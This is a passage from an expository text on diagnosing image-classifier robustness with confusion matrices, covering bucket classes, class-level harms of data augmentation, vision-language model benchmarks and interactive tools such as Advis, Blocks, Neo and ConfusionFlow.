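Bucket classes and block patterns can also occur together. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) repeated the graph for VOC2012, a smaller set of photographs, and weighted the arrows by the number of images. Many images again ended up with one of a few labels, but similar classes, such as cats and dogs, were also strongly linked.

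However, the labels that dominate under an attack may differ from those that dominate under noise. In tests on another network, CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal pattern changed 85% of the labels, while a random pattern of the same size changed only 10%.

### Augmentation that harms some classes

Developers often transform training images too, hoping the classifier will learn to ignore the changes. This is called data augmentation. A common form, Random Resized Crop, cuts a random rectangle out of each training photograph and enlarges it. For the food app, this seems an obvious way to handle pictures that cut off part of the plate.

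Data augmentation can reduce accuracy on some classes even when the test images are clean. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet and varied the minimum share of the image that a crop could cover. They then identified the 50 classes that lost the most accuracy at a minimum of 8%, the strongest and most widely used setting.

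| Training method | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong crops (8% or more of the picture) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild crops (60% or more) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Strong crops, but none for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Strong crops, adjusted for 50 classes that attracted errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Compared with mild crops, strong crops raised average accuracy by about two percentage points but lowered it by about five points on 50 classes selected for their large drops. Chance probably accounts for part of that loss, because the classes were selected this way and each has only 50 validation images.

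Ambiguous labels account for much more of the loss. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the analysis with labels that allow several correct answers per picture, the average loss for the 50 classes fell from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. For "barn spider", an extreme case, accuracy on the original labels was 63% with fairly mild crops and 47% with strong ones. With the multiple-answer labels, the strong crops gave the best result for this class.

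Most of the remaining confusions were between related classes. Excluding animals, whose labels are especially unreliable, about 53% of the confusions in the most affected classes were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards, and 16% involved near-synonyms, such as "monitor" and "screen". The last 10% were between unrelated classes, such as bath towels and pillows, and Kirichenko and colleagues consider these potentially the most worrying.

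The third and fourth rows of the table show two attempts to repair the damage. One, which Balestriero and colleagues had tried earlier, was to stop cropping the training images of the harmed classes, but this made the damage much worse. Kirichenko and colleagues explain why using cars and wheels. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but still be labelled "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Leaving the wheel images uncropped doesn't prevent this, because the car images are still cropped.

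They instead looked for classes that received more wrong predictions as the crops got stronger, and chose a crop strength for each one that minimised its false positives and false negatives together. This recovered 2.4 points for the harmed classes and lost only 0.1 points overall. In a confusion matrix, the row for wheels shows that the network misses them, but the column for cars shows that the crop strength to change is the one for cars. An analyst who looked only at recall would have tried to fix wheels instead.

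Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar confusions after cropping and after random colour changes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that combine training images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures class-dependent effects by how much augmentation widens the gap between the best and worst classes. This measure is easy to calculate, but it depends on only two classes and would miss changes among the rest.

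### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent robustness research often concerns vision-language models, which process both images and text. Its main results are mostly averages over classes or questions. Sometimes there is no fixed list of classes. If one question is about whether an animal is a cat or a dog and the next is about the colour of a car, the wrong answers don't fit into an ordinary confusion matrix.

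This work breaks down results in other ways. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) evaluates each model in 133 distorted settings: 42 corruptions at three severities each, and seven transformations without a severity scale. It reports the largest drop in accuracy over all settings, the largest drop at low severity, and the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. A developer could use these figures to detect a distortion that severely reduces accuracy, but not to find a class on which the model performs very badly.

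*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a transition table, because it separates the questions a model answered correctly on the clean image from those it got wrong. The study covered 13 models, tested on multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, partly through unstable changes from wrong to right, which an average would count as an improvement. Sui and colleagues deliberately chose images for which corruption affects the answers, so such changes are probably less common on ordinary photographs.

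CLIP and similar models can also work as classifiers. They convert the image and a short description of each class into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and choose the class whose embedding is closest to that of the image. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP with two similar models, SigLIP and ALIGN, in six fields of application. In a task that involved recognising people, ALIGN was the most accurate on clean images, but a small amount of noise reduced its accuracy almost to the level of guessing. CLIP and SigLIP lost much less accuracy.

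The accuracy here is balanced accuracy, also called macro recall. With $K$ classes, guessing at random gives an expected balanced accuracy of $1/K$, and so does always predicting the same class. ALIGN's errors may therefore have been scattered over all the classes or concentrated in a bucket class, and a confusion matrix would show which.

There is some reason to suspect a bucket class in models of this kind. *Mint* (2025) found that CLIP's image embeddings become more alike under corruption, even for images of different classes, and that the drop in accuracy correlates strongly with the drop in variation between classes. If most of the embeddings moved towards the same point, the model would assign images of all kinds to the classes nearest that point. But the correlation alone doesn't show that this happens, since the errors could also be spread over many classes.

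CLIP's results on ImageNet-C could answer this, because the benchmark has a fixed list of 1,000 classes. *Uniformity First* (2025) tested CLIP on all 15 of the benchmark's corruptions and found that better text descriptions, including ones that mentioned the corruption, couldn't make up for the lost accuracy. It measures overall accuracy and properties of the embeddings, but not per-class errors.

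Even averages can be hard to compare. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) averages over seven corruptions chosen because they affect vision-language models more than others do, so its figures should look worse than an average over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. A study of 84 CLIP models under ten types of corruption found that the image encoder's design strongly affects sensitivity to blur, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

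Recent papers on ordinary classifiers often report averages too. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* plots accuracy at each severity of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 19 corruptions, while *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* compares two concept-based models with a figure for each corruption. Neither result shows whether the frog class still becomes a bucket class under noise.

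### Causes and frequency in use

Because benchmark images are fixed, other researchers can check whether a pattern recurs in their own models. Stimberg and colleagues released their altered images for this purpose but withheld the code that generates them, to avoid helping people evade filters. Finding that every network labels noisy images as frogs would still not explain why they do.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested whether distortions in the training images affect which class a network predicts. Using CIFAR-10, it added Gaussian noise to the images of two classes, blur to two others, fog to a third pair and a brightness change to a fourth, and left the last two classes clean. On test images from all ten classes with one of these corruptions, the network often predicted one of the two classes that had that corruption in training. Bucket classes can therefore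 arise because a network has learned to associate a distortion with a class. The experiment did not test whether ordinary frog photographs share a feature with Gaussian noise.

Benchmarks also don't measure how often a distortion occurs in practice. Wang and colleagues note that the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C don't cover all the variation in real pictures, and they cite research in which earlier synthetic datasets failed to measure how robust models are to that variation.

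The developer of an app has to supply these frequencies. Suppose noise makes the food app's classifier mistake 20% of curries for soup, and blur makes it mistake 5%. If 2% of her users' photographs are noisy and 40% are blurred, noise causes this error in 0.4% of all curry photographs and blur in 2%. Blur is then the bigger problem, although its cell in the difference matrix is a quarter as large.

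## A case study of both charts in one system: Advis

The food app's engineer needs results for her own users' photographs, which no benchmark can supply. Advis, the program Tagscherer wrote for his 2018 thesis, would let her calculate them. It runs several classifiers on a set of labelled pictures, distorts the pictures, runs the classifiers again and displays the changes. The user can go from a radar chart to a confusion matrix, and from there to individual images.

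Advis is an extension of TensorBoard, Google's browser-based viewer for neural networks. It includes six networks, two sets of labelled images and six distortions: rotation, cropping, skewing, noise, an adversarial pattern and a filter that repaints a photograph in the style of a famous painting. Users can add their own by writing short Python modules. Newer classifiers have long outperformed all six networks, but the method of moving from chart to matrix to image doesn't depend on them.

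### From a list of models to a single image

The user selects distortions and sets their strength. For rotation, the user sets a range of angles, and Advis draws one at random for each distorted picture. Advis has no fixed severity levels, so a score for rotation covers the whole range. A preview of four distorted pictures changes as the user moves the sliders. When rotation leaves corners empty, Advis fills them with mirrored parts of the picture. Black corners might have caused errors, like the "clock" labels in the benchmark of obfuscated images.

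A sidebar then lists the models, with the average change in their scores over the selected distortions. Clicking a score opens a table with the figures for each distortion, and ticking a model adds its outline to the radar chart. The chart has one axis per distortion and plots the change in a score rather than the score itself, so the user has to check each model's clean accuracy in the table.

Tagscherer added the radar chart late. His design sketches from February 2018 had no way to compare models, and the chart first appears in those from June. The tables contain all the chart's numbers but cover one model at a time, while the chart shows several models together. Users can also click a corner of the chart to select the model and distortion it represents. The built-in models and distortions give 36 possible pairs.

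The user can then open the confusion matrix for the original images, the distorted images or the difference between the two. In Advis, the matrix mainly helps the user find an image worth studying. Tagscherer first tried a plain grid of thumbnails, which was impractical with thousands of pictures. He also considered Squares and the Confusion Wheel, two displays that show the classifier's confidence, but decided that 1,000 classes would overload them.

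Dragging a rectangle over cells of the matrix brings up the images they contain. Each entry has a thumbnail, the actual class, the predicted class and three bars. The bars show the classifier's confidence in the correct label before the distortion, its confidence afterwards, and the drop between the two. Sorting by this drop separates the images the classifier had recognised with high confidence from those it had barely got right.

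This restores the confidence scores and the images themselves, which a confusion matrix leaves out. However, in difference mode the list shows the predictions for the distorted images, so if noise makes the classifier mislabel a cat, selecting the diagonal won't include that cat. To find it, the user would have to select the diagonal of the original matrix and sort by lost certainty. Advis doesn't offer a transition table, although it could have, since it calculates both predictions for every image.

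For a single image, Advis shows the predictions before and after the transformation side by side. It can also create many rotated versions of the image and sort them by angle, so the user can see roughly where the classifier starts to fail. Prasad, van Sloun and colleagues (2024), who presented *ProactiV*, a later tool for the same problem, call identifying such breaking points essential for improving models.

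### Fitting 1,000 classes on a screen

A confusion matrix of 1,000 classes has a million cells, too many to show as numbers on one screen. Advis uses WordNet, which links each noun to broader ones. It follows these links upwards from the ImageNet classes to build a tree, then lists the classes in tree order along both axes, so breeds of dog are next to each other.

Tagscherer considered two other designs before choosing the final one. The first showed only the broadest groups in the matrix, and clicking on a cell opened the groups inside it. But this hid errors that crossed the boundary of an open group, which would make it hard to spot a bucket class that draws images from the whole matrix. The second showed every cell, with the complete tree along the edges, but the tree became cluttered.

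The final design first shows the entire matrix in colour, without numbers, with two levels of the tree beside it. As the user zooms in, the headings move outwards and narrower groups replace them, down to single classes. Grid lines and counts fade in at high zoom. A strip along the edge shows which larger groups the visible classes belong to.

The user can also hide the diagonal. Its cells turn white, and Advis recalculates the colour scale from the remaining cells. On undistorted images, this revealed the same kind of blocks along the diagonal that Alsallakh and colleagues had found.

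The order of the classes matters for blocks but not for vertical lines, because all the cells of a line share one column in any order. The tree still helps the user judge whether the rows with cells in that line are related.

Two inconsistencies in the thesis can mislead a reader of its matrices. The first concerns the sign of the difference matrix. According to the main text, Advis subtracts the distorted matrix from the original, which would give a bucket class negative values. The captions instead describe changes from original to distorted images, with decreases in red and increases in blue, which would give a bucket class positive values. The captions agree with the definition used for the earlier examples, $D = C' - C$. A reader who is unsure can check the diagonal. If the distortion lowers accuracy, the diagonal loses images overall, so its main colour stands for losses.

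The second inconsistency is in the axes. The thesis's introduction to confusion matrices puts actual classes in the columns and predicted classes in the rows, so a bucket class would appear as a horizontal line. In the case studies, however, images with the same predicted label form a vertical line, so the columns in Advis must hold the predicted classes.

### Choosing a model for the food app

Tagscherer demonstrates Advis in three scenarios. In the first, the engineer, Alice, adjusts the sliders for rotation, cropping and noise until the preview resembles her users' photographs. Her app will suggest five labels for each picture, so she compares models by top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. This suits her app better than the confusion matrix, which counts only the first guess. If noise moved the correct label, "pizza", from first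 to third place, the matrix would record an error, but her users would still find it in the list.

Inception V3 has a top-5 accuracy of 100% on clean images and loses 11% of it on average over the three distortions, which leaves about 89%. ResNet V2 starts at 98% and loses 13%, which leaves about 85%. Alice chooses Inception V3.

She would probably have made the same choice without distorting anything. Tagscherer also evaluated all six models on the 50,000 clean validation images of ImageNet, and the same two networks came first and second:

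| Model | Top-5 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception V3 | 92.85% | 76.02% | 76.02% | 76.72% | 75.71% |
| ResNet V2 | 89.58% | 70.53% | 70.53% | 70.88% | 70.05% |
| VGG 19 | 87.86% | 68.11% | 68.11% | 68.69% | 68.69% |
| Inception V1 | 87.72% | 67.16% | 67.16% | 68.02% | 66.71% |
| Inception 5h | 87.37% | 66.70% | 66.70% | 68.09% | 66.40% |
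| MobileNet V1 | 86.93% | 66.36% | 66.36% | 68.38% | 66.07% |

The columns for top-1 accuracy and recall are identical. ImageNet has exactly 50 validation images in each class, and with $K$ equally large classes among $n$ images, macro recall is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{C_{ii}}{n/K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K} C_{ii},$$

which is the formula for accuracy. Advis lets users choose which metrics to display, but on this dataset recall adds nothing to top-1 accuracy. Precision does add something. MobileNet V1 has the lowest recall of the six, but its precision is higher than that of Inception V1 and Inception 5h.

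The F1 score of 68.69% printed for VGG 19 must be a mistake. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it can't exceed the ordinary mean of precision and recall, which is 68.40% for this model. The printed score is the same as the model's precision, so it is probably a copying error. For the other five models, F1 is lower than both precision and recall, which means that Tagscherer averaged the per-class F1 scores. The harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall would lie between those two values.

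The 100% for Inception V3 in Alice's scenario also needs an explanation, because the same network reaches only 92.85% on ImageNet. Luck can't account for the difference. Even with just 100 test images, a network with a true top-5 accuracy of 92.85% would have about a 0.06% chance of making no mistakes.

The most likely reason is that the pictures were easier. Alice and her food photographs are fictional, and the thesis uses the same list of model results for its second scenario, where it identifies the test set as 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that they collected new pictures, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. If they dropped the pictures that the classifier got wrong, the rest would be easy for similar networks.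 Inception V3 would have an unfair advantage if it or a closely related network had supplied the labels.

The pictures are also a poor substitute for phone photographs. *SCOOTER* (2025), which describes a method for testing adversarial images on people, rejects this dataset partly because some of its pictures have watermarks or look otherwise altered. It also criticises such datasets for unrealistically standardising the width and height of their images. Alice's decision illustrates how to use the program, but these problems make it weak evidence about which network copes best with pictures of food.

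Advis also calculates its performance metrics from a random sample of adjustable size, and the thesis doesn't give the size used in the scenarios. With all 1,000 images, a gap between 89% and 85% would have a margin of error of about 3 points for a single distortion, so Inception V3's lead would probably be real. With 100 images, the margin would be about 9 points.

### MobileNet V1 under noise

In the second scenario, Alice's app has become popular and her server is overloaded. She hires Bob, who knows more about neural networks and wants to run the classifier on the users' phones. Inception V3 is too large for that. MobileNet V1 is small enough, but its top-5 accuracy falls by 20%, the second-worst result in the list.

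The radar chart shows Bob that MobileNet V1 falls behind Inception V3 mainly under noise. MobileNet V1 loses an average of 20 points over three distortions, or roughly 60 in total, compared with 33 for Inception V3. If the two models lose about the same amount under rotation and cropping, and the chart uses the same scores as the list, noise accounts for nearly all of the 27-point difference.

Bob clicks on MobileNet's noise corner to select this combination and opens the difference matrix. The diagonal has faded, and a handful of vertical lines show that the network now gives the same few labels to unrelated pictures. He drags a rectangle over one line and gets a list of noisy images that the network labelled "fountain". Then he sorts them by lost certainty and picks an image that the network had recognised confidently before he added noise.

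The competition set has 1,000 images for 1,000 classes, or about one per class. This is only an average, because Kurakin and colleagues don't report how the images are spread over the classes, so some classes may have several and others none. An invented example with exactly one image per class shows what such a difference matrix can contain:

| Actual class | Fountain | Panda | Tram | Teapot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
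| Fountain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panda | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tram | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Teapot | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Column total | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each row describes a single image. If its label changes, the row has one −1 and one +1, and otherwise it has only zeros. Gains and losses therefore can't cancel out within a cell, so the matrix records every change of label. But it gives almost no information about any one class. A class with one image has a recall of either 0% or 100%, and the Wilson interval for one correct answer out of one is 21% to 100%. If the network mislabels the only panda, Bob can't conclude that it is bad at recognising pandas under noise.

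The vertical lines are much better evidence, because they combine many images. When each class has only one image, a long line must also come from many classes. The thesis gives no counts for the lines, but the effect is probably large, because Bob can see it in the zoomed-out matrix.

### Retraining the last layers

Bob next looks for the part of the network that fails. Advis draws the network as a diagram and colours each layer by how similar its activations are for the original and distorted images. Activations are the numbers that a layer passes to the next one. Tagscherer first measured the ordinary distance between the two sets of activations, but the result depended too much on the size of the layer, so he switched to cosine similarity, which compares only their pattern.

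For Bob's chosen image, the similarity under rotation rises between the last pooling layer, which averages the features the network has found, and the final convolution, which turns them into class scores. The similarity under noise falls between the same two layers. Bob concludes that the network still finds useful features in noisy images but combines them badly at the end.

This diagnosis depends on a single image, which Bob chose because the network failed on it badly. Another image might show a different pattern. Advis can average the similarities over many images, which would have been a better basis for the diagnosis.

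Bob tests his idea by retraining only the last layers. He adds a noisy copy of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and trains on 80,000 of the 100,000 images. After 3,000 training steps, he loads the retrained network into Advis. Tagscherer reports that the network's robustness to noise has doubled and that the vertical lines have disappeared from the matrix, though some scattered errors remain. Tagscherer describes these results as intermediate because he chose the training settings by intuition and kept the run short.

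The improvement supports part of the diagnosis. If noise had destroyed all the useful information in the earlier layers, changing the last ones couldn't have recovered it. The lines may be missing because every class in the training data had as many noisy pictures as clean ones, so noise no longer pointed to "fountain" or any other class. But Bob didn't retrain the same layers on clean pictures alone, so he can't tell how much of the improvement came from the noisy pictures and how much from retraining itself.

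The word "doubled" is hard to interpret without the scores. Advis lists changes in accuracy, so "doubled" probably means that the drop in accuracy under noise was halved. That could happen even if the network got worse on clean pictures. For example, if noise lowered accuracy from 90% to 50% before retraining and from 80% to 60% afterwards, the drop would have halved, but accuracy under noise would have risen by only 10 points.

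Accuracy on clean images may decline, because Bob trained the last layers from scratch on at most 50 different photographs per class, while the standard ImageNet training set has between 732 and 1,300. This decline would matter to Alice, since most of her users' photographs may not be noisy.

Bob also tested the network on the same kind of noise he had used for training, so the result shows that MobileNet V1 can adapt to this noise, but not that it has become more robust in general. It might do no better on blurred photographs or on grainy phone pictures taken in a dim restaurant. Bob could have used Advis to test the old and new versions on cropping, rotation and stronger noise in only a few clicks.

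Bob's validation data is also weak because he split the 100,000 pictures at random, without keeping the two copies of each photograph together. For about 80% of the 20,000 validation pictures, the other copy was in the training set, so high validation accuracy could partly come from training on the same photographs. The comparison in Advis doesn't have this problem because it uses the competition images. Kurakin and colleagues chose pictures for the competition that had never been in a public dataset, and Bob checked them for overlap.

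However, because Bob trained on the ImageNet images, he could no longer use them as a larger test set. With 50 images per class instead of about one, he could at least have looked for classes with very large losses. He could have kept all 50,000 validation images for the comparison by training on part of the official training set.

### Unrelated pictures labelled "strainer"

In the third scenario, Alice's app accepts pictures of all kinds and sorts them with Inception 5h, a fast version of Inception V1. Pictures with obvious contents start to appear in the wrong categories. Alice finds that they are copies of older uploads, each with the same faint pattern added, and suspects a competitor. She extracts the pattern and loads it into Advis as a new distortion.

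The difference matrix shows a fading diagonal and one vertical line. When Alice selects part of the line, she sees unrelated pictures that the network has labelled "strainer". The layer diagram also differs from Bob's. The activations for the original and altered picture are almost the same in the first layer and diverge more with each layer. This fits an attack that changes the picture very little but the prediction completely, although Alice, like Bob, looks at only one image.

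The result is less surprising than it seems in the story, because the researchers who introduced universal perturbations had already described dominant labels that attract many classes. Tagscherer included Inception 5h because those researchers had used it in their published code. The scenario confirms that an interactive matrix makes such a label easy to find. Tagscherer also wanted to know how the same pattern would affect Inception V1, which has a very similar structure, but the scenario doesn't include that comparison. It would have shown whether Alice could stop the attack by switching networks.

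Alice instead removes all recent pictures with the label "strainer" and blocks new ones with the same characteristics. The matrix can help her judge this remedy, because its "strainer" column shows how many unaltered pictures she would delete, including photographs of real strainers. The errors outside that column are altered pictures that would stay online under other wrong labels. The competitor could also evade the block with a new pattern that leads to a different label.

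She could have noticed the attack earlier from a daily count of labels. The matrix is useful afterwards, when she needs to know which pictures the network is mislabelling.

### Invented users

In the scenarios, Alice and Bob always open the right display, notice the important pattern and draw a sensible conclusion from it. Tagscherer wrote the scenarios and knew the program better than anyone, so they can't show whether a real engineer would find the vertical lines, or how long that would take. No outside experts evaluated Advis, and Tagscherer leaves structured feedback from them to future work.

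Sietzen (2022) describes Perturber, a later interactive program that lets users alter the input to an image classifier and watch how the network responds. Experts used it in online sessions of about an hour and came up with several hypotheses about the networks, and quantitative experiments then confirmed two of them. Bob also forms a hypothesis from the displays and tests it by retraining, but in his case the person who formed the hypothesis was the designer of Advis.

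The users in the scenarios are fictional, but the numbers are real measurements. To check them, other people would need the models and pictures, the strength of each distortion, the number of images and the scores of the retrained network. In the scenarios, Tagscherer describes how Alice set the distortions by eye but gives no values for them. A slightly stronger noise setting could change the shape of the radar chart and perhaps the order of the models.

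## Other interactive matrices and what they add

In Advis, users can open the images counted in any cell of a confusion matrix, but each matrix covers only one distortion setting and counts only the classifier's top prediction. Other tools add class groups, prediction scores, sequences of matrices and live control of the input. Most were developed mainly with unaltered inputs, so analysts who use them to test robustness often have to supply the transformed images.

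### Class groups in Blocks

Alsallakh and colleagues used a program called Blocks to find the two large blocks of natural objects and artefacts in ImageNet. The program places a tree of class groups beside the confusion matrix and orders the classes in both by the same hierarchy. If a dataset has no hierarchy, or its hierarchy doesn't produce blocks, the user can run a seriation algorithm, which reorders the classes to bring frequently confused ones together. The user can then select one block and run the algorithm again inside it, building a hierarchy step by step.

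The ordering also makes errors outside the blocks stand out. Alsallakh and colleagues call these block outliers and consider them especially interesting because they involve classes that seem unrelated. A cell of a 1,000-class matrix may be only one pixel wide, so Blocks can draw a faint halo around each non-empty cell. The halo makes isolated errors easier to see but also shades neighbouring cells that may contain no errors.

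Besides the greyscale test described earlier, Alsallakh and colleagues rotated the ImageNet pictures by 90 degrees. Accuracy dropped by 55% for vehicles, 50% for buildings, 45% for hoofed mammals and 39% for aquatic birds, but by only 4% for invertebrates. The network also did well on balls and flowers, probably because they are round, and on zebras, which it can recognise by their texture. Invertebrates appear at many angles in the training pictures, while most hoofed mammals appear in the same pose. Retraining the network on rotated mammals would show whether this difference explains why accuracy dropped more for hoofed mammals.

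For the food app, colour may matter more than rotation. Several classes of fruit and vegetables were insensitive to rotation, whereas the greyscale test had worsened the classification of food more than that of almost any other group.

Alsallakh and colleagues also used Blocks to improve a network. They watched AlexNet's confusion matrix during training and saw the major blocks after one pass through the training data. They then added branches that predicted broad class groups from the early layers, and retrained the network. Its top-5 error fell from 19.6% to 13.0%, and they attribute the whole gain to the class hierarchy. However, the branches also give the early layers a more direct training signal, which might help even if the groups were random. A control with random groups would separate the two effects.

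### Groups and multiple labels in Neo

Görtler and colleagues based Neo on their survey of 20 Apple practitioners. Of these, 11 wanted to see measures such as precision and recall next to the matrix, nine worked with class hierarchies, and 11 had data with several labels per item, for example both "apple" and "ripe". The survey went to people who regularly use confusion matrices, so these shares may not apply to developers in general.

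Neo divides every count by the total, which turns the matrix into a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ of the actual label $X$ and the predicted label $Y$. If a model predicts both a fruit and its taste, with three options for each, there are $3^4 = 81$ combinations of actual and predicted labels. Neo offers three ways to fit them into a flat matrix:

- Marginalisation adds up the results over all tastes, leaving a matrix of fruits.
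- Conditioning keeps only the items with a chosen label, such as apples, and shows how the model confuses their tastes.
- Nesting repeats the tastes under each fruit, so all 81 combinations remain visible.

In one case study, Görtler and colleagues examined a simple classifier on 47,872 Wikipedia comments. It found only about 2,000 of roughly 5,000 mildly toxic comments. Conditioning the matrix on comments that also expressed identity hate showed that the classifier recognised mild toxicity more reliably in them, though it still missed some. Nesting showed that it also missed many severely toxic comments.

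Neo can also collapse a class group into a single row and column or zoom in on one group. Both operations can hide the effects of a transformation. Collapsing hides confusion within a group, as in the earlier example of rotated cats and dogs. Zooming hides confusion with other groups, because it keeps only the images whose true and predicted labels are both in the group.

Suppose that a classifier sees 100 greyscale lemons and labels 40 lemon, 10 orange and 50 fungus. Its recall for lemons is 40%. In a matrix restricted to citrus fruit, the 50 lemons labelled fungus disappear, and recall appears to be

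$$P(Y=\text{lemon} \mid X=\text{lemon},\ Y\in\text{citrus}) = \frac{40}{40+10} = 80\%.$$

The real greyscale errors went mostly to other groups, so an analyst who zoomed in on food would have missed most of them.

Neo could compare distortions if the analyst added the distortion type as another label, with the same value for actual and predicted. Conditioning on noise would then give the confusion matrix for noisy images, and marginalisation would give the average over all distortions. Nesting would place one matrix per distortion along the diagonal. This is an inference from how the operations work, since Görtler and colleagues don't apply Neo to transformed images. They propose for future work a similar analysis using other information about an image, such as object size.

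### Prediction scores in Squares and the Confusion Wheel

Squares and the Confusion Wheel show the classifier's prediction scores, which a confusion matrix omits. According to *ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019), Squares draws histograms of these scores, which the user can unfold to inspect individual items. Small line charts give an impression of each class's confusions. A controlled study has also compared Squares with a confusion matrix.

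In the Confusion Wheel, by Alsallakh and colleagues, each class is a sector of a ring. The sector contains a histogram of the classifier's scores for that class, with low scores near the inside of the ring and high scores near the outside. Colours separate correct predictions from errors. Bands across the middle connect confused classes, and a band's width at each end shows how many errors go in that direction.

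The main case study uses the 10,992 handwritten digits mentioned earlier, with classifiers trained on only 100 of them. One classifier, which compares each digit with its five nearest training examples, missed many sevens. The wheel showed that it had often given these digits a score of 10% to 30% for "seven". When the analyst selected this range, the program ranked the digits' features by how well they separated the missed sevens from other digits. The height of one point on the pen stroke separated them well, so the analyst added a rule that changed the label to "seven" for certain combinations of score and height.

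The rule corrected 591 digits and spoiled 13 on the 80% of the data used to design it. On the other 20%, it corrected 141 and spoiled 3. This is good evidence that the pattern was real. But the program displays the results for both parts while the user adjusts the rule, so the second part isn't a fully independent test. A third set that the user never saw while adjusting the rule would be a better test.

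The wheel can also colour each item by whether another classifier would improve or worsen its result. An analyst could use this to test robustness by treating the clean and noisy runs as two classifiers. The colours would then separate losses from gains, and the histograms would show whether most of the losses were images that already had low scores in the clean run.

However, high scores don't always mean a prediction is reliable. In the digits study, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent, gave its chosen label a score of at least 90% for 88.9% of the digits. A neural network did so for only 50.7%. Yet for some digits, the naive Bayes classifier was less accurate when its score was higher. Before comparing two models' histograms under noise, an analyst should check how often each model is right at a given score.

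As Tagscherer noted when designing Advis, neither display suits 1,000 classes. In a wheel 1,000 pixels across, each class would have about three pixels along the rim, with 499,500 pairs of classes to connect. Alsallakh and colleagues also concede that a matrix shows confusions more accurately than the bands do. The wheel therefore better suits a dataset with about ten classes, or a few classes the analyst has already picked out in a matrix.

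### Confusion over a sequence

ConfusionFlow replaces the number in each cell with a small chart of how that number changes during training. By default, the chart is a coloured strip that gets darker as confusion increases. If the user loads several models or datasets, the cell stacks their strips. Class names replace the diagonal, and an extra row and column show each class's false positives and false negatives.

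Hinterreiter and colleagues used ConfusionFlow to compare a network's errors on the CIFAR-10 test set with its errors on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and much smaller test set for the same classes. The errors looked similar for most pairs of classes, but the network confused cars and trucks about twice as often on the new set. The difference persisted throughout training.

This persistence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network was tested on the same images each time. If the new set contains unusually truck-like cars, they could cause errors throughout training. A doubling in one cell may also be due to chance. Suppose each class has 200 test images and each confusion has a true rate of 3%. The expected count in a cell is then six errors, with about a 2% chance of 12 or more. Among 90 cells, one or two would reach 12 by chance. Cars and trucks are a plausible pair to confuse, but a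 confidence interval for the difference would make the finding more convincing.

Another case study looked at active learning, in which an algorithm or a person chooses which examples to label next. With 50 labelled handwritten digits, one strategy reached almost 60% accuracy and another almost 55%, and their accuracy curves looked similar. But the confusion between fours and nines developed very differently under the two strategies, which the researchers took as a sign that the strategies have complementary strengths.

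The same layout could follow severity instead of training time, although Hinterreiter and colleagues don't use it that way. Each strip would start with the clean images and end with severity five. In this invented continuation of the earlier noise example, the classifier sees the same 100 cats at every severity:

| Predicted label | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat | 90 | 86 | 78 | 69 | 58 | 50 |
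| Dog | 8 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Frog | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 31 | 40 |

A difference matrix for severity five would show only two more cats labelled dog than on clean images. The sequence shows that this confusion peaked at severity two, with five more than on clean images. For an app whose users take only slightly noisy pictures, these errors would matter more than the severity-five matrix suggests.

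Each distortion type would need its own strip, because noise, blur and fog have no natural order. The strips would still contain only totals, so they couldn't show whether the cats labelled dog at severity two were the same ones labelled frog at severity five. Hinterreiter and colleagues plan a companion tool, InstanceFlow, that tracks how individual items' labels change during training. Applied to severities, it would show how each item's label changes from one severity to the next.

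ConfusionFlow's main drawback is the space it needs. It works well for up to about 15 classes and can be used for about 20. To analyse the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, Hinterreiter and colleagues tried merging them into 20 groups. The network had trouble telling the different trees apart at all, but merging them hid this, and the trees seemed to be the only group that escaped overfitting (doing better on the training images than on new ones).

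### Changing a scene by hand

The tools described so far all start from a fixed set of inputs. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, in which the user creates new inputs by changing a 3D scene. The scene contains a dog, a vehicle or a 3D model uploaded by the user. Sliders control more than 20 properties, including the camera angle, lighting, texture and background. As the user moves a slider, the network's five most likely labels update immediately, and heat maps show which parts of the picture activate selected units of the network.

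Because the scene is artificial, the user can change one property without affecting the others. For example, when the dog lost its texture but kept its shape, an ordinary Inception V1 network labelled it a piggy bank, while a version trained on adversarial images labelled it a Siberian husky. The user can also turn a dog gradually into a cat, though the stages in between have no correct label.

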